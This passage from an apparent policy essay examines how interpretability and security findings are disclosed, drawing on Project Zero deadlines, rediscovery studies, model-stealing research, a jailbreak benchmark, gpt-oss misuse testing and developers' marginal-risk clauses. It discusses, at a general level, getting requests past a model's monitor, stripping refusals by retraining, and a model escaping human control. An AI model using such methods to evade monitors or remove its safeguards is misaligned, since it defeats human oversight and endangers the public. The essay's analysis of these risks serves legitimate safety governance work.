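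Noyce and Evans's defence, that the work is difficult, applies poorly to interpretability research. A biology paper leaves out practical knowledge that a reader can acquire only in the lab, whereas working code includes most of what a reader needs to run it. The defence therefore suits only interpretability papers released without code, and AI agents are weakening it even for those.

Success also spreads differently. Each person in Hong and colleagues' trial had to grow her own cells, so the average success rate was the right thing to measure. Since one person can alter an open-weight model for everybody, what matters there is whether anyone succeeds at all. If *n* people try independently and each has a probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

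1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 300 people each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is already about 95%. A new tool that doubles each person's chance raises this only to nearly 100%. But if each person starts with a 0.01% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 3%, and a tool that multiplies each person's chance by ten raises it to 26%. A trial with beginners might record no successes with or without the tool, and so miss the change. For alterations that nobody has yet managed, researchers would learn more by testing a few skilled engineers.

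Removing a model's refusals harms nobody by itself, so it is also necessary to measure how much more the altered model helps someone than a search engine would. The biology trials provide part of that measurement. In mid-2025, novices who used leading models with the safety classifiers switched off were not clearly better at finishing laboratory work than novices with the internet alone. A tool for removing safeguards from models of that generation would probably have given such people little extra help in the laboratory. The same tool could do much more damage when applied to a later model that teaches laboratory skills well, even if the tool had been public for years.

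## Coordinated disclosure of security flaws

A three-month delay to the horsepox paper would have protected almost nobody, since governments could hardly have vaccinated everyone against smallpox in that time. The company that makes a web browser, however, can fix a flaw and send the fix to every user. Computer security researchers therefore often use *coordinated disclosure*, in which they report a flaw privately to whoever can fix it, wait a set period and then publish. To follow this procedure, a researcher has to find out who can fix the problem and how long that will take, which the already-public criterion does not address.

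### Deadlines

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has one of the best-known sets of disclosure deadlines. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor (the company or project responsible for the software) has 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. A vendor that needs slightly longer can ask for a 14-day grace period. If attackers are already using the flaw against real people, the deadline is 7 days and the grace period is 3.

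| What the vendor does | Day on which details become public |
|---|---|
| Releases a patch on day 47 | 77 |
| Releases a patch on day 100, with a grace period | 120 |
| Releases no patch and gets no grace period | 90 |
| Patches a flaw already in use by attackers on day 5 | 35 |
| Patches such a flaw on day 9, with a grace period | 37 |
| Releases no patch for such a flaw and gets no grace period | 7 |

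The deadline gives vendors a reason to hurry. Google Project Zero (2019) observed that one vendor became 40% faster at responding over seven years and that another doubled the regularity of its security updates. The team credits its policy, though vendors were under other pressures too. It has extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. One of these cases, which took 216 days, was Spectre and Meltdown, design flaws in processors from several manufacturers.

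In July 2025, the team began a trial of an earlier and much shorter notice. Willis (2025) announced that the team would publicly name the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. People who depend on the product then know that a fix should be coming, but not how the flaw works.

Even a short notice can help attackers. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, reports that experienced attackers may need only a hint that a particular piece of code contains a flaw in order to find it. Naming only the product reveals much less. An interpretability group could similarly announce that a company's monitor has a blind spot without mentioning the kind of request that gets through.

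### When attackers already know

The seven-day rule applies when people who might do harm already have the information, which is the situation the already-public criterion addresses. The warning is then more urgent, because people are being attacked while the vendor works on a patch. But if the vendor patches the flaw in time, Google Project Zero still holds back the details for 30 days, even though at least one attacker has them.

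This makes sense because that attacker is rarely the only one who wants to use the flaw, and users don't all install a patch on the day it appears. A flaw can therefore still be dangerous after it has been made public and fixed. Ablon and Bogart note that most attacks rely on flaws already known. Nearly a million machines were still infected with Conficker, a malicious program, six years after its discovery.

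Publishing a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) adds to this danger. The professionals in the RAND study took a median of 22 days to build one after finding a flaw. A published exploit saves people with similar skills that time and gives less skilled attackers a program they might never have managed to build.

If the vendor misses the seven-day deadline, the team publishes the details while the flaw is still unfixed. This is defensible because users under attack may be able to protect themselves, for example by switching off the affected program. To do that, they need to know which program is affected, but not how to build a finished exploit.

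Suppose an interpretability group finds a way to get requests past a closed model's monitor, then learns that members of a criminal forum are already doing so. The already-public criterion would allow the group to release its code. Under coordinated disclosure, the group would tell the developer that day, set a short deadline and withhold the code until the developer had changed the monitor.

Developers could also help researchers learn what attackers know. In *Escaping the Doom Loop*, Google committed to saying publicly when it has evidence that someone has exploited a flaw in its products. If AI developers made a similar commitment, research groups would learn much more about what misusers know than they can from the existence of an earlier paper.

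### How often two people find the same flaw

A researcher may suspect that attackers know about a flaw without any evidence that they are using it. Security researchers call it *rediscovery* when two parties independently find the same flaw. A common argument for publishing is that somebody else would have found the flaw anyway, and the strength of that argument depends partly on how often rediscovery happens.

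Two studies from 2017 reached very different estimates of how often different people find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart obtained data on more than 200 exploits from a private group that they call BUSBY. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016 and used *zero-day* flaws, for which no public patch existed. Other people found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in a typical year, 0.87% over 90 days, and about 40% over the whole 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before someone disclosed the flaw behind it.

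Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined 2,679 mostly serious flaws in four widely used pieces of software and counted how many had been reported by more than one party. The rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic, but OpenSSL's records were poor. For example, they listed only one discoverer for the Heartbleed flaw, which two groups had found within days of each other.

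The gap is even wider over short periods. After three months, the rate was 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android, compared with less than 1% in the RAND data.

The studies reached different results mainly because they counted different flaws. BUSBY looked for flaws that its customers could use quietly, and may have used different search methods from people who report flaws to vendors. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public also found the flaws in this one collection. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had chosen to report, often in programs whose makers pay rewards. Many people search such programs at once, so more than one of them is likely to find the easier flaws.

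Both studies probably miss some rediscoveries, because criminals don't usually report what they find and honest researchers have little reason to report a flaw again once a patch is out. Some of the duplicates Herr and colleagues counted may be false, since people sometimes use several names to claim a reward more than once. Neither study measured how often two secretive groups hold the same flaw, which would be the most useful figure for a government deciding whether to keep a flaw secret.

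The lower estimate strengthens a government's case for keeping a flaw secret to use for spying, because a patch would protect the public from little if few others will find the flaw. Keeping the flaw is much riskier if the higher estimate is right. Even at the lower rate, the risk grows with the number of flaws the government keeps. If rediscoveries are independent, the chance that others find at least one of 20 flaws within a year is about 69% at Ablon and Bogart's rate and 93% at the overall rate that Herr and colleagues found.

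For a researcher who wants to protect people, it makes sense to tell the vendor about a flaw at either rediscovery rate, even while keeping it from the public. At the lower rate, others probably won't find the flaw during a few months of public silence. They are more likely to find it at the higher rate, so the vendor should hurry. But even for Android, about four in five flaws had no recorded second discoverer after three months, so the chance that someone else will find a flaw is a weak reason to publish it immediately.

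These figures may be too low for 2026, because many people now search code with the same few AI models, and Herr and colleagues point out that people using the same tool can find the same flaw. Nobody appears to have measured a rediscovery rate for interpretability research. Individual cases exist, such as Chalnev's independent work on a method close to Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how often researchers find something that nobody else has.

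### Recovering part of a closed model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used coordinated disclosure for a discovery about the internals of closed models, reported in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, and one member worked at OpenAI. They found that an ordinary customer could recover the final layer of some OpenAI and Google models, along with each model's width (the length of its activation lists), by sending queries. For two older OpenAI models, recovering the whole layer cost less than $20.

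According to the team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers had a working demonstration in November 2023. In December they warned every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several others in case a variant of the attack worked there. Google changed its service after 90 days, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the team then published. Both companies restricted a combination of settings that customers had been able to use, which made the attack much more expensive but not impossible.

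The team had OpenAI's permission to test its models and deleted the data afterwards. The paper describes the technique in full and gives the widths of three older models that OpenAI was retiring. It leaves out the widths of two GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request. The team chose not to extract the full layer from those two.

The technique and the widths needed different treatment. The companies could make the technique less useful by changing their services, so it made sense to publish it after a delay. But a company can't change the width of a model that is already in use, so publishing the width would have revealed just as much after 90 days. Many interpretability papers also combine a method with facts about a model, and a group can publish one without the other.

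Finlayson and colleagues found the same weakness at about the same time. Carlini and colleagues cite this as evidence that malicious people would probably have found it too. That is a fair argument for publishing eventually, but weaker evidence about what criminals already knew, and Carlini's team still gave the companies time to respond. The team had discovered the basic method in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, so even people who have an idea may take years to find a use for it.

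### A flaw that nobody depended on yet

The waiting period exists to protect users, but some flaws are found before a system has any users. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review, but nobody had deployed it. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

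No user had to install a patch, so waiting another 30 days to publish would have protected nobody. Publication also warned anyone who was planning to adopt the scheme. Interpretability researchers may be in the same position when they find a weakness in a proposed safeguard. If a new kind of probe is easy to fool, they can do the most good by reporting this before any company relies on it. They would first need to check that no deployed system shares the weakness.

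The case also suggests that rediscovery might quickly become common. The attack took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage, which many governments and companies could afford if they had a comparable model.

### Where models differ from ordinary software

A software patch works largely because it protects the person who installs it, but someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model has no reason to install a safer version. Ablon and Bogart call a flaw "immortal" if it is in a product that its maker no longer updates. Every weakness in a model, including the one behind the refusal finding, is likewise immortal for anyone who keeps an old copy.

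Advance notice can still be useful for these models. Many people use them through hosting companies, which can add filters, and the developer may be able to strengthen its next model before releasing it. But if no host or developer can act in that time, a 90-day wait only postpones the harm, and the group has to decide whether to publish the details at all.

Interpretability researchers may also struggle to decide whom to warn. The same property can appear in models from a dozen developers and in thousands of altered copies whose makers use pseudonyms. Warning everybody would amount to publication. Warning only the largest developers would protect most users of hosted models, but would give those companies an advantage over smaller ones. Coordinated disclosure worked for Spectre and Meltdown, which affected processors from several manufacturers, but the process took more than twice the usual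 90 days. Those manufacturers were also far easier to identify than everyone who has modified an open-weight model.

Some findings can't be fixed by correcting code. How a model represents a concept may depend on everything it learned in training, and its developer may not know how to train it differently without damaging other abilities. Ninety days is a reasonable time for repairing a program, but it is an arbitrary deadline for a problem that needs new research. A group could instead set a deadline for a stopgap, such as a filter, and agree to review the details later. Without any deadline, a developer could call every embarrassing finding a research problem and delay publication indefinitely.

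### Weighing what a fix can achieve

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, faced these problems when it tested how well models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past safeguards. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) collected attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and invented none of their own. Across eight open-weight models, the attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from about 11% to 19%.

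Although many of these attacks were already public, MLCommons did not release its prompts, templates or code, or reveal which attacks it had used. It shares this material only with authorised auditors and trusted researchers. One reason was that a ready-made collection would make misuse easier. Another was that developers could train their models on the published prompts and improve their scores without making the models safer. The decision was therefore only partly about danger, since the second reason would justify secrecy even if nobody wanted to misuse the prompts.

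Maple and colleagues distinguish information that merely documents a weakness from information that substantially reduces the effort, skill or resources needed to exploit it. Drawing on earlier work, they also propose that release decisions take account of a weakness's severity, transferability, scalability and patchability, along with its possible later consequences. They don't say how much weight each factor should have. Roughly, transferability is how many other systems the weakness affects, scalability is how cheaply people can exploit it again and again, and patchability is how far someone can fix it. The four factors separate the cases discussed here quite well:

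| Factor | Recovering part of a closed model | The attack on HAWK | A way to weaken safeguards in several open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Low, since it revealed one layer | Potentially high, but nobody used HAWK yet | Depends on what the models can do |
| Transferability | Services with the same settings | One known scheme | Several families of models |
| Scalability | Up to several thousand dollars per model | Nothing to attack yet | One altered copy can serve everyone |
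| Patchability | High, since companies could change their services | High, since the designers could withdraw it | None for copies already downloaded |

Adding these factors into a single score would be a mistake, because the first three affect how much harm a release could do, while patchability determines whether waiting would reduce that harm. If a weakness is severe but patchable, the group should report it privately and set a deadline, after which it can publish most of what it knows. If an equally severe weakness can't be patched, the details may be as dangerous in a year as they are today.

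MLCommons treated each decision to publish as irreversible and judged material by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm. This makes sense for severe weaknesses that nobody can patch, but it would be excessive for most interpretability research, which poses little danger.

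## Open-weight releases and the moving baseline

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so the debate over open-weight models has raised many of the same questions as the debate over sensitive research. It also made *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds compared with a stated baseline, a common term in AI policy. Researchers promoted the term to correct warnings about open models that ignored what people could already do without them. AI companies have since used it to explain when they might weaken their own safeguards, often comparing risk with a baseline that rises whenever someone releases a better model.

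### What marginal risk was meant to correct

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, traces the idea to a policy brief that urged people to compare open models with closed models or older technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this advice into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The paper's 25 authors included people from Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which all had an interest in open models, though Princeton and Stanford researchers led the work.

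Kapoor and colleagues were responding to studies that showed what an open model could do but not what it added. One study had found that open models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Kapoor and colleagues replied that this information was also on the internet. They cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone.

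Their method has six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of dangers ranging from phishing to biological weapons against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six was enough to show that open models increased the risk, but did not conclude that the six were wrong.

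The method does not always favour release. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to software that searches for security flaws, they found little added risk, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new models too. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images made without the subject's consent. People had long used Photoshop to make these images, and users of a single Telegram bot had generated more than 100,000 of them. But people could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, and non-experts could then use the adapted models easily. Anyone who checked only whether such tools were already public would have missed this added risk.

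Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, cover unforeseen dangers, or get developers to coordinate. The lack of coordination becomes a serious problem when many developers apply the method one after another.

### How OpenAI judged gpt-oss

OpenAI used this kind of comparison when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested the model as a determined attacker might modify it. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and could retrain gpt-oss but not build a similar model from scratch.

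The team first rewarded a copy of the model for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to almost zero while it kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and in hacking, using 264 practice challenges. The team compared the results with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model.

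The choice of o3 mattered because OpenAI had judged it below the "High" level in its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

| Test | Result for gpt-oss after training for misuse |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better than o3 on one test and worse on the other three |
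| Four biology tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit | On average about equal to o3, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse than o3. By the team's estimate, solving 75% would take 367 attempts at each challenge |
| Simulated computer networks | No successes without hints, as with every model tested |

On most of OpenAI's biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the ordinary version of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little capability in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. In the version published at ICLR, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) described the "net new harm" as limited. That claim is stronger than the tests can support, because they measured only what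 the models could do. The team acknowledged that other factors, such as how easy a model is to retrain, could also affect the added risk.

The comparison with other open models was somewhat unfair to gpt-oss because the team trained only gpt-oss for misuse. It therefore underestimated what an attacker could do with the other models and probably overestimated what gpt-oss added, which strengthens its conclusion that gpt-oss added little.

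The comparison with o3 is more doubtful. For biology, the team used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate the help an attacker might get by tricking the public version. Few attackers would get that much help, so the baseline was probably too high. OpenAI could also improve o3's safeguards or withdraw it, but it can't do either for downloaded copies of gpt-oss. A closed model is therefore a poor baseline for an open one unless people can misuse it as easily and for as long.

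The baseline moved even during the study. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio finished its analysis, so it tested neither. OpenAI had also recently begun treating ChatGPT Agent, another of its closed models, as "High" in biology. Wallace and colleagues warned developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could raise risk to dangerous levels without any one release adding much.

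### Choosing a baseline

Alaga and Chen (2025) distinguish two baselines in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A *pre-AI* baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI* baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant.

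Suppose that 5% of beginners can complete a dangerous task with 2023 technology, 20% can do it with the best public model and 21% can do it with a new model. The new model raises the success rate by 16 percentage points over the pre-AI baseline but by only one point over the post-AI baseline. A government planning its defences needs the first figure, while a developer that wants to know what difference its own release will make needs the second. A company that reports only a "small marginal risk" could be using either baseline.

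Percentages can also mislead, because a 5% increase in a common harm is much worse than a 5% increase in a rare one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) compares deaths from heart attacks with deaths from shark attacks and recommends stating increases in absolute terms. It also warns against counting the models that competitors are expected to release. If every company did this, each could behave recklessly because it expected the others to do the same.

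According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most mature safety-critical industries judge risk against set criteria and a stable baseline. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones, but Williams and colleagues note that their rule is that a new system must not be more dangerous than the current state of the art. This rule doesn't permit a small increase in risk with each new system. A new train also usually replaces an old one, whereas a new open-weight model adds to those people have already downloaded.

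### What companies' policies allow

The same GovAI researchers found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors, some only implicitly.

| Company | What its framework said in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. |
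| OpenAI | It might adjust its safeguards if it could rigorously confirm that a competitor had released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It would have to announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk and remain more protective than the competitor. |
| Google DeepMind | It might lower its recommended security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security. |
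| Meta | A model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without that particular model. |
| Microsoft | It considered what a model added to available tools and information, including open-weight models. |
| Amazon | It considered whether a model gave material help beyond public research and existing tools, such as internet search. |

Under Meta's definition, if two companies released equally dangerous models, each could argue that the catastrophe would have happened without its own model. Neither model would then reach the threshold, although together they made the catastrophe possible.

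Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause when the company introduced it. The clause has the strictest conditions in the table, but it still lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards as a competitor weakens its own, provided that OpenAI's remain somewhat better.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". The company dropped this approach in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) listed as current on 2 December, explains that overall risk depends on several developers, and that if one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research.

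The new policy makes Anthropic's use of marginal risk easier to scrutinise. If the company judges that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, but justifies continuing partly by comparison with other developers, it must describe that comparison in a published report. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says these reports cover both overall and marginal risk, so readers can see if overall risk is growing even when marginal risk stays small.

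However, disclosure doesn't cap the overall risk. Anthropic commits to delaying its most capable models, if necessary, in two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have one can make a strong case for safety. Neither commitment would therefore apply if even one competitor had a comparable model and couldn't make a strong case for safety. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but doesn't promise to.

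OpenAI still uses its *Preparedness Framework* alongside the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The newer framework compares a model's help with known biological and chemical threats to the help available from 2021 tools. For judging help with new weapons, Anthropic's policy gives a similar baseline as an example, a world with only the best models of 2023. Both companies therefore use an old baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, but leave themselves room to consider current competitors when deciding how to respond.

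According to Williams and colleagues, Commitment 6 of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies take comparable open models into account when they decide how well to secure their own against theft. It is less clear whether companies may do the same for safeguards against harmful use or behaviour. There is good reason to treat the two differently. Heavy security achieves little if a thief can download an equally capable model. But if a popular chatbot stops refusing dangerous requests, it may help many people who would never have looked for the open model.

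### How small increases add up

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which comparisons with competitors could erode safety standards. In the sudden one, a single company releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, and the others loosen theirs to avoid losing business. The developer of a closed model can later correct the mistake, but if the model is open-weight, the lower standard may last as long as the downloaded copies do.

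The other is gradual. Each company accepts a small increase in risk, and nobody keeps track of the total. Suppose that a rule lets each new open-weight model exceed the best public one by 5% on some measure of dangerous capability. If every release uses the full allowance, capability after *n* releases is

starting level × 1.05ⁿ

If each release raises the baseline by 5%, as the rule allows, the baseline will be about 2.65 times its starting level after twenty releases. At one release a month, this would take less than two years. A limit of 5% above the original baseline would block the second release.

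| Increase allowed each time | After 5 releases | After 10 releases | After 20 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.05 times | 1.10 times | 1.22 times |
| 5% | 1.28 times | 1.63 times | 2.65 times |
| 10% | 1.61 times | 2.59 times | 6.73 times |

A smaller allowance slows the growth only if developers don't release models more often. They could also divide a large improvement into several small ones. A model 27% more capable than the best public one would break the 5% rule, but a developer could reach the same level in five permitted releases.

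Measurement error makes the problem worse. Some of the results for gpt-oss had margins of error several percentage points wide. If each of ten releases scores three points higher than the one before, on a test that can't reliably detect a difference of less than five, every developer can truthfully report no clear increase even though the score has risen by 30 points overall.

A 5% increase in capability does not necessarily mean a 5% increase in harm. Suppose a dangerous task has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and a model raises the chance of success at each step from 60% to 63%. The chance of completing the whole task rises from about 0.6% to 1.0%, a relative increase of 63%. But better defences could reduce harm even as models improve, which is why Kapoor and colleagues included defences in their method.

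Some risks accumulate even if the models don't improve, so the existence of one dangerous model doesn't make the next one harmless. Williams and colleagues note that the number of people harmed by bad health advice is likely to grow with the number of users exposed to it. They also point out that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model could double the risk.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model increases marginal risk rather than being one more equally effective tool. But according to Williams and colleagues, it has also warned that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep".

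### The case against holding open models back

A fixed baseline would in theory stop the growth, but it could block a model's release even after an equally dangerous one had become freely available. The public would lose the new model's benefits, and attackers would use the existing one. This is the best argument for comparing each release with what is already public.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues more broadly that developers should be free to release powerful open models unless there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. For example, banks can block suspicious payments, and laboratories that make DNA to order can control dangerous materials. The article also argues that if open models always lag behind, businesses and public agencies will have to depend on a few companies whose systems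 they can't inspect or run privately. It cites more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models as a sign of how much people do with open weights.

These benefits are real, but the article understates the risk. It claimed in August 2025 that even the best models offered bad actors only "negligible advantages". By then, OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not determine whether the model had passed a danger threshold. Both companies had found enough evidence to take burdensome precautions, though neither decision proved that the models would cause harm.

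The argument about existing models also works only until the total risk becomes unacceptable. At that point, refusing to release another equivalent model would achieve little, because people would already have the dangerous ones on their computers. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. For open-weight models, this means acting before the threshold, because nobody can recall them after release.

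AI Frontiers proposes that governments could, if necessary, require outside testing before release and a documented decision. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones. It also warns that comparing models at release can't establish how much harm a model will do, because users may retrain it later. These measures could identify a dangerous increase without holding back every capable open model.

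Some companies prefer to release open models only when closed models are more capable. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the best closed models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later.

The protection gained by keeping open models behind the frontier depends on the size of the gap. A three-month gap would give defenders about as long to prepare for a new capability as Project Zero gives a company to fix a single software flaw. Open models would still reach every level that closed models reach, three months later. The delay is therefore a useful precaution only if developers and governments use it to study the closed models and strengthen defences.

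### When one interpretability tool justifies the next

Interpretability groups can raise their own baseline in the same way. For example, one group could publish a method for removing safeguards and point out that retraining already does this. A second could turn the method into a convenient program and cite the first. A third could make the program work on any new model, and a fourth could add instructions for an AI agent to run it. Each release would differ only slightly from the previous one, but the last would let a beginner do what previously took an engineer.

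Suppose 100 people can misuse the original method and each new release increases that number by 20%. After five releases, about 249 people can. The releases added about 20, 24, 29, 35 and 41 people, so no group saw an increase of more than about 41 from its own release. A group that compared its tool with the original method would also have counted the people added by earlier releases.

However, a steady increase is more likely with methods and general-purpose code, which carry over to new models, than with tools trained for a single model. Groups should therefore pay particular attention to how much easier methods and code have become to use over several releases. A trained tool is better compared with what people can already do to that model, including by retraining it.

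The model is a second moving baseline, since the same tool can do more harm on a more capable model. If version one of a tool worked only on weak models and version two also works on a much more capable one, comparing the two programs leaves out most of the added risk, even if the group publishing version two is right that it is hardly better than version one.

OpenAI's study suggests how a group could test this. The group could try to misuse its tool on the most capable open model, then do the same with the best public alternative, using the same fixed amount of time and computing power for each. It should take equal care with both, since a weaker attempt with the older tool would make the new one look more dangerous than it is. Comparing the new tool with the original method and with the unaltered model would also show how much the whole series of tools had added.

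The group would not have to publish everything it made for the test. Wallace and colleagues described their training in general terms but did not release the models they had trained for misuse. They judged that the benefits of describing the procedure outweighed the help it might give attackers. An interpretability group could likewise publish its measurements but withhold the attack that produced them, so that the attack would not become the next group's baseline.

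## Release tiers and how they should change as models become more capable

In a tiered release, the public gets part of the work and a smaller group, or nobody, gets the rest. A simple form is to publish a tool's measurements while withholding the attack behind them. Goodfire used another form when it offered approved researchers the features it had removed. With tiers, a research group doesn't have to choose between full publication and secrecy. But unless the group decides in advance who counts as approved and how long the restrictions last, it will have to improvise when the first request arrives.

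### What a tier rule has to specify

A rule for a release tier has to specify which outputs it covers, who may have them, under what conditions, after what delay, and who decides. A promise to share sensitive tools with trusted researchers leaves most of this unspecified. For example, a doctoral student who asks for the tools can't tell whether she counts as trusted, whether she may show her results to her supervisor, or how long she will wait for an answer.

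A more complete rule for a sparse autoencoder might let anyone download the autoencoder without the labels for weapons-related features. Researchers could get those labels too if they proved their identity, described a project, and agreed in writing not to pass the labels on. A committee that includes people from outside the group would answer each request within 30 days. The restriction would end after a year unless the committee gave reasons for renewing it. These details are invented, and a group might choose quite different ones, but applicants would know what they had to do and when to expect an answer.

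Describing the output precisely is probably the hardest part. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) criticize US policies on dangerous research for relying on scientists to judge whether a harmful result is "reasonably anticipated", a standard that different people will apply differently. They propose five levels for biological data, with no restrictions on the vast majority of it, but their definitions of the four upper levels use the same phrase. They accept that somebody will have to translate the levels into lists of virus families, data types and quantities. An interpretability rule would need similar lists, because people could easily disagree about what "sensitive features" means. They would be less likely to disagree about "labels for features that respond to instructions for making explosives, in any model above a stated score on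 a stated test".

Release conditions can depend on how people get access. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts these tools into four risk levels and sets easier conditions for using a hosted service than for downloading the full tool. At the third level, people who want to download the tool must prove their identity and give a reason for needing it. Anyone with a verified identity and a relevant affiliation may use it through a hosted service, because the operator can watch for unusual activity. This approach would suit labelled features, since a service like Neuronpedia could let people search them without releasing the complete list.

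Proposals differ most over who should decide. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, has said that the company treats no research area as automatically safe to publish, weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and has a formal review for difficult cases. He thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company regards as safe to publish, so outsiders know that a procedure exists but can't check how consistently Anthropic applies it.

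*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) instead proposes that regulators run the tiers for access to AI systems. Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board for virus data, because funders and universities may be too close to the scientists they oversee. The board itself would review only the more worrying kinds of experiment. For ordinary work, the lead scientist would classify it and a local committee would check it. Interpretability could use an even lighter system, since few of its outputs are dangerous. Research groups would classify their own work and refer doubtful cases to someone who gains nothing from publication.

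### Existing schemes

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* covers tests of whether AI models could help people cause biological harm. It recommends publishing the research question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted researchers, developers and government agencies would also receive full threat scenarios and detailed methods. Only those who need to act on a specific weakness, such as the model's developer, would learn how to exploit it. They could share this more widely after a fix or a set period (the Forum's example is 12 months).

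The release tier can depend on the result. A report would normally name the models tested, but not if one of them had a weakness that could significantly increase the risk. Some experts think developers should reveal more when they claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, so that others can check the claim. But if developers did this consistently, readers could infer from silence that a test had gone badly. Developers could avoid this by committing in advance to publish certain facts, such as the overall risk level, whatever the result.

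The guidelines also contain something close to the already-public criterion, since they allow a report to name a tested model that is already publicly available. The Forum admits that naming the model may increase the hazard, but thinks it gives outside security experts a chance to deal with the problem. That is a good reason when a developer still controls the model, but a weaker one for an open-weight model.

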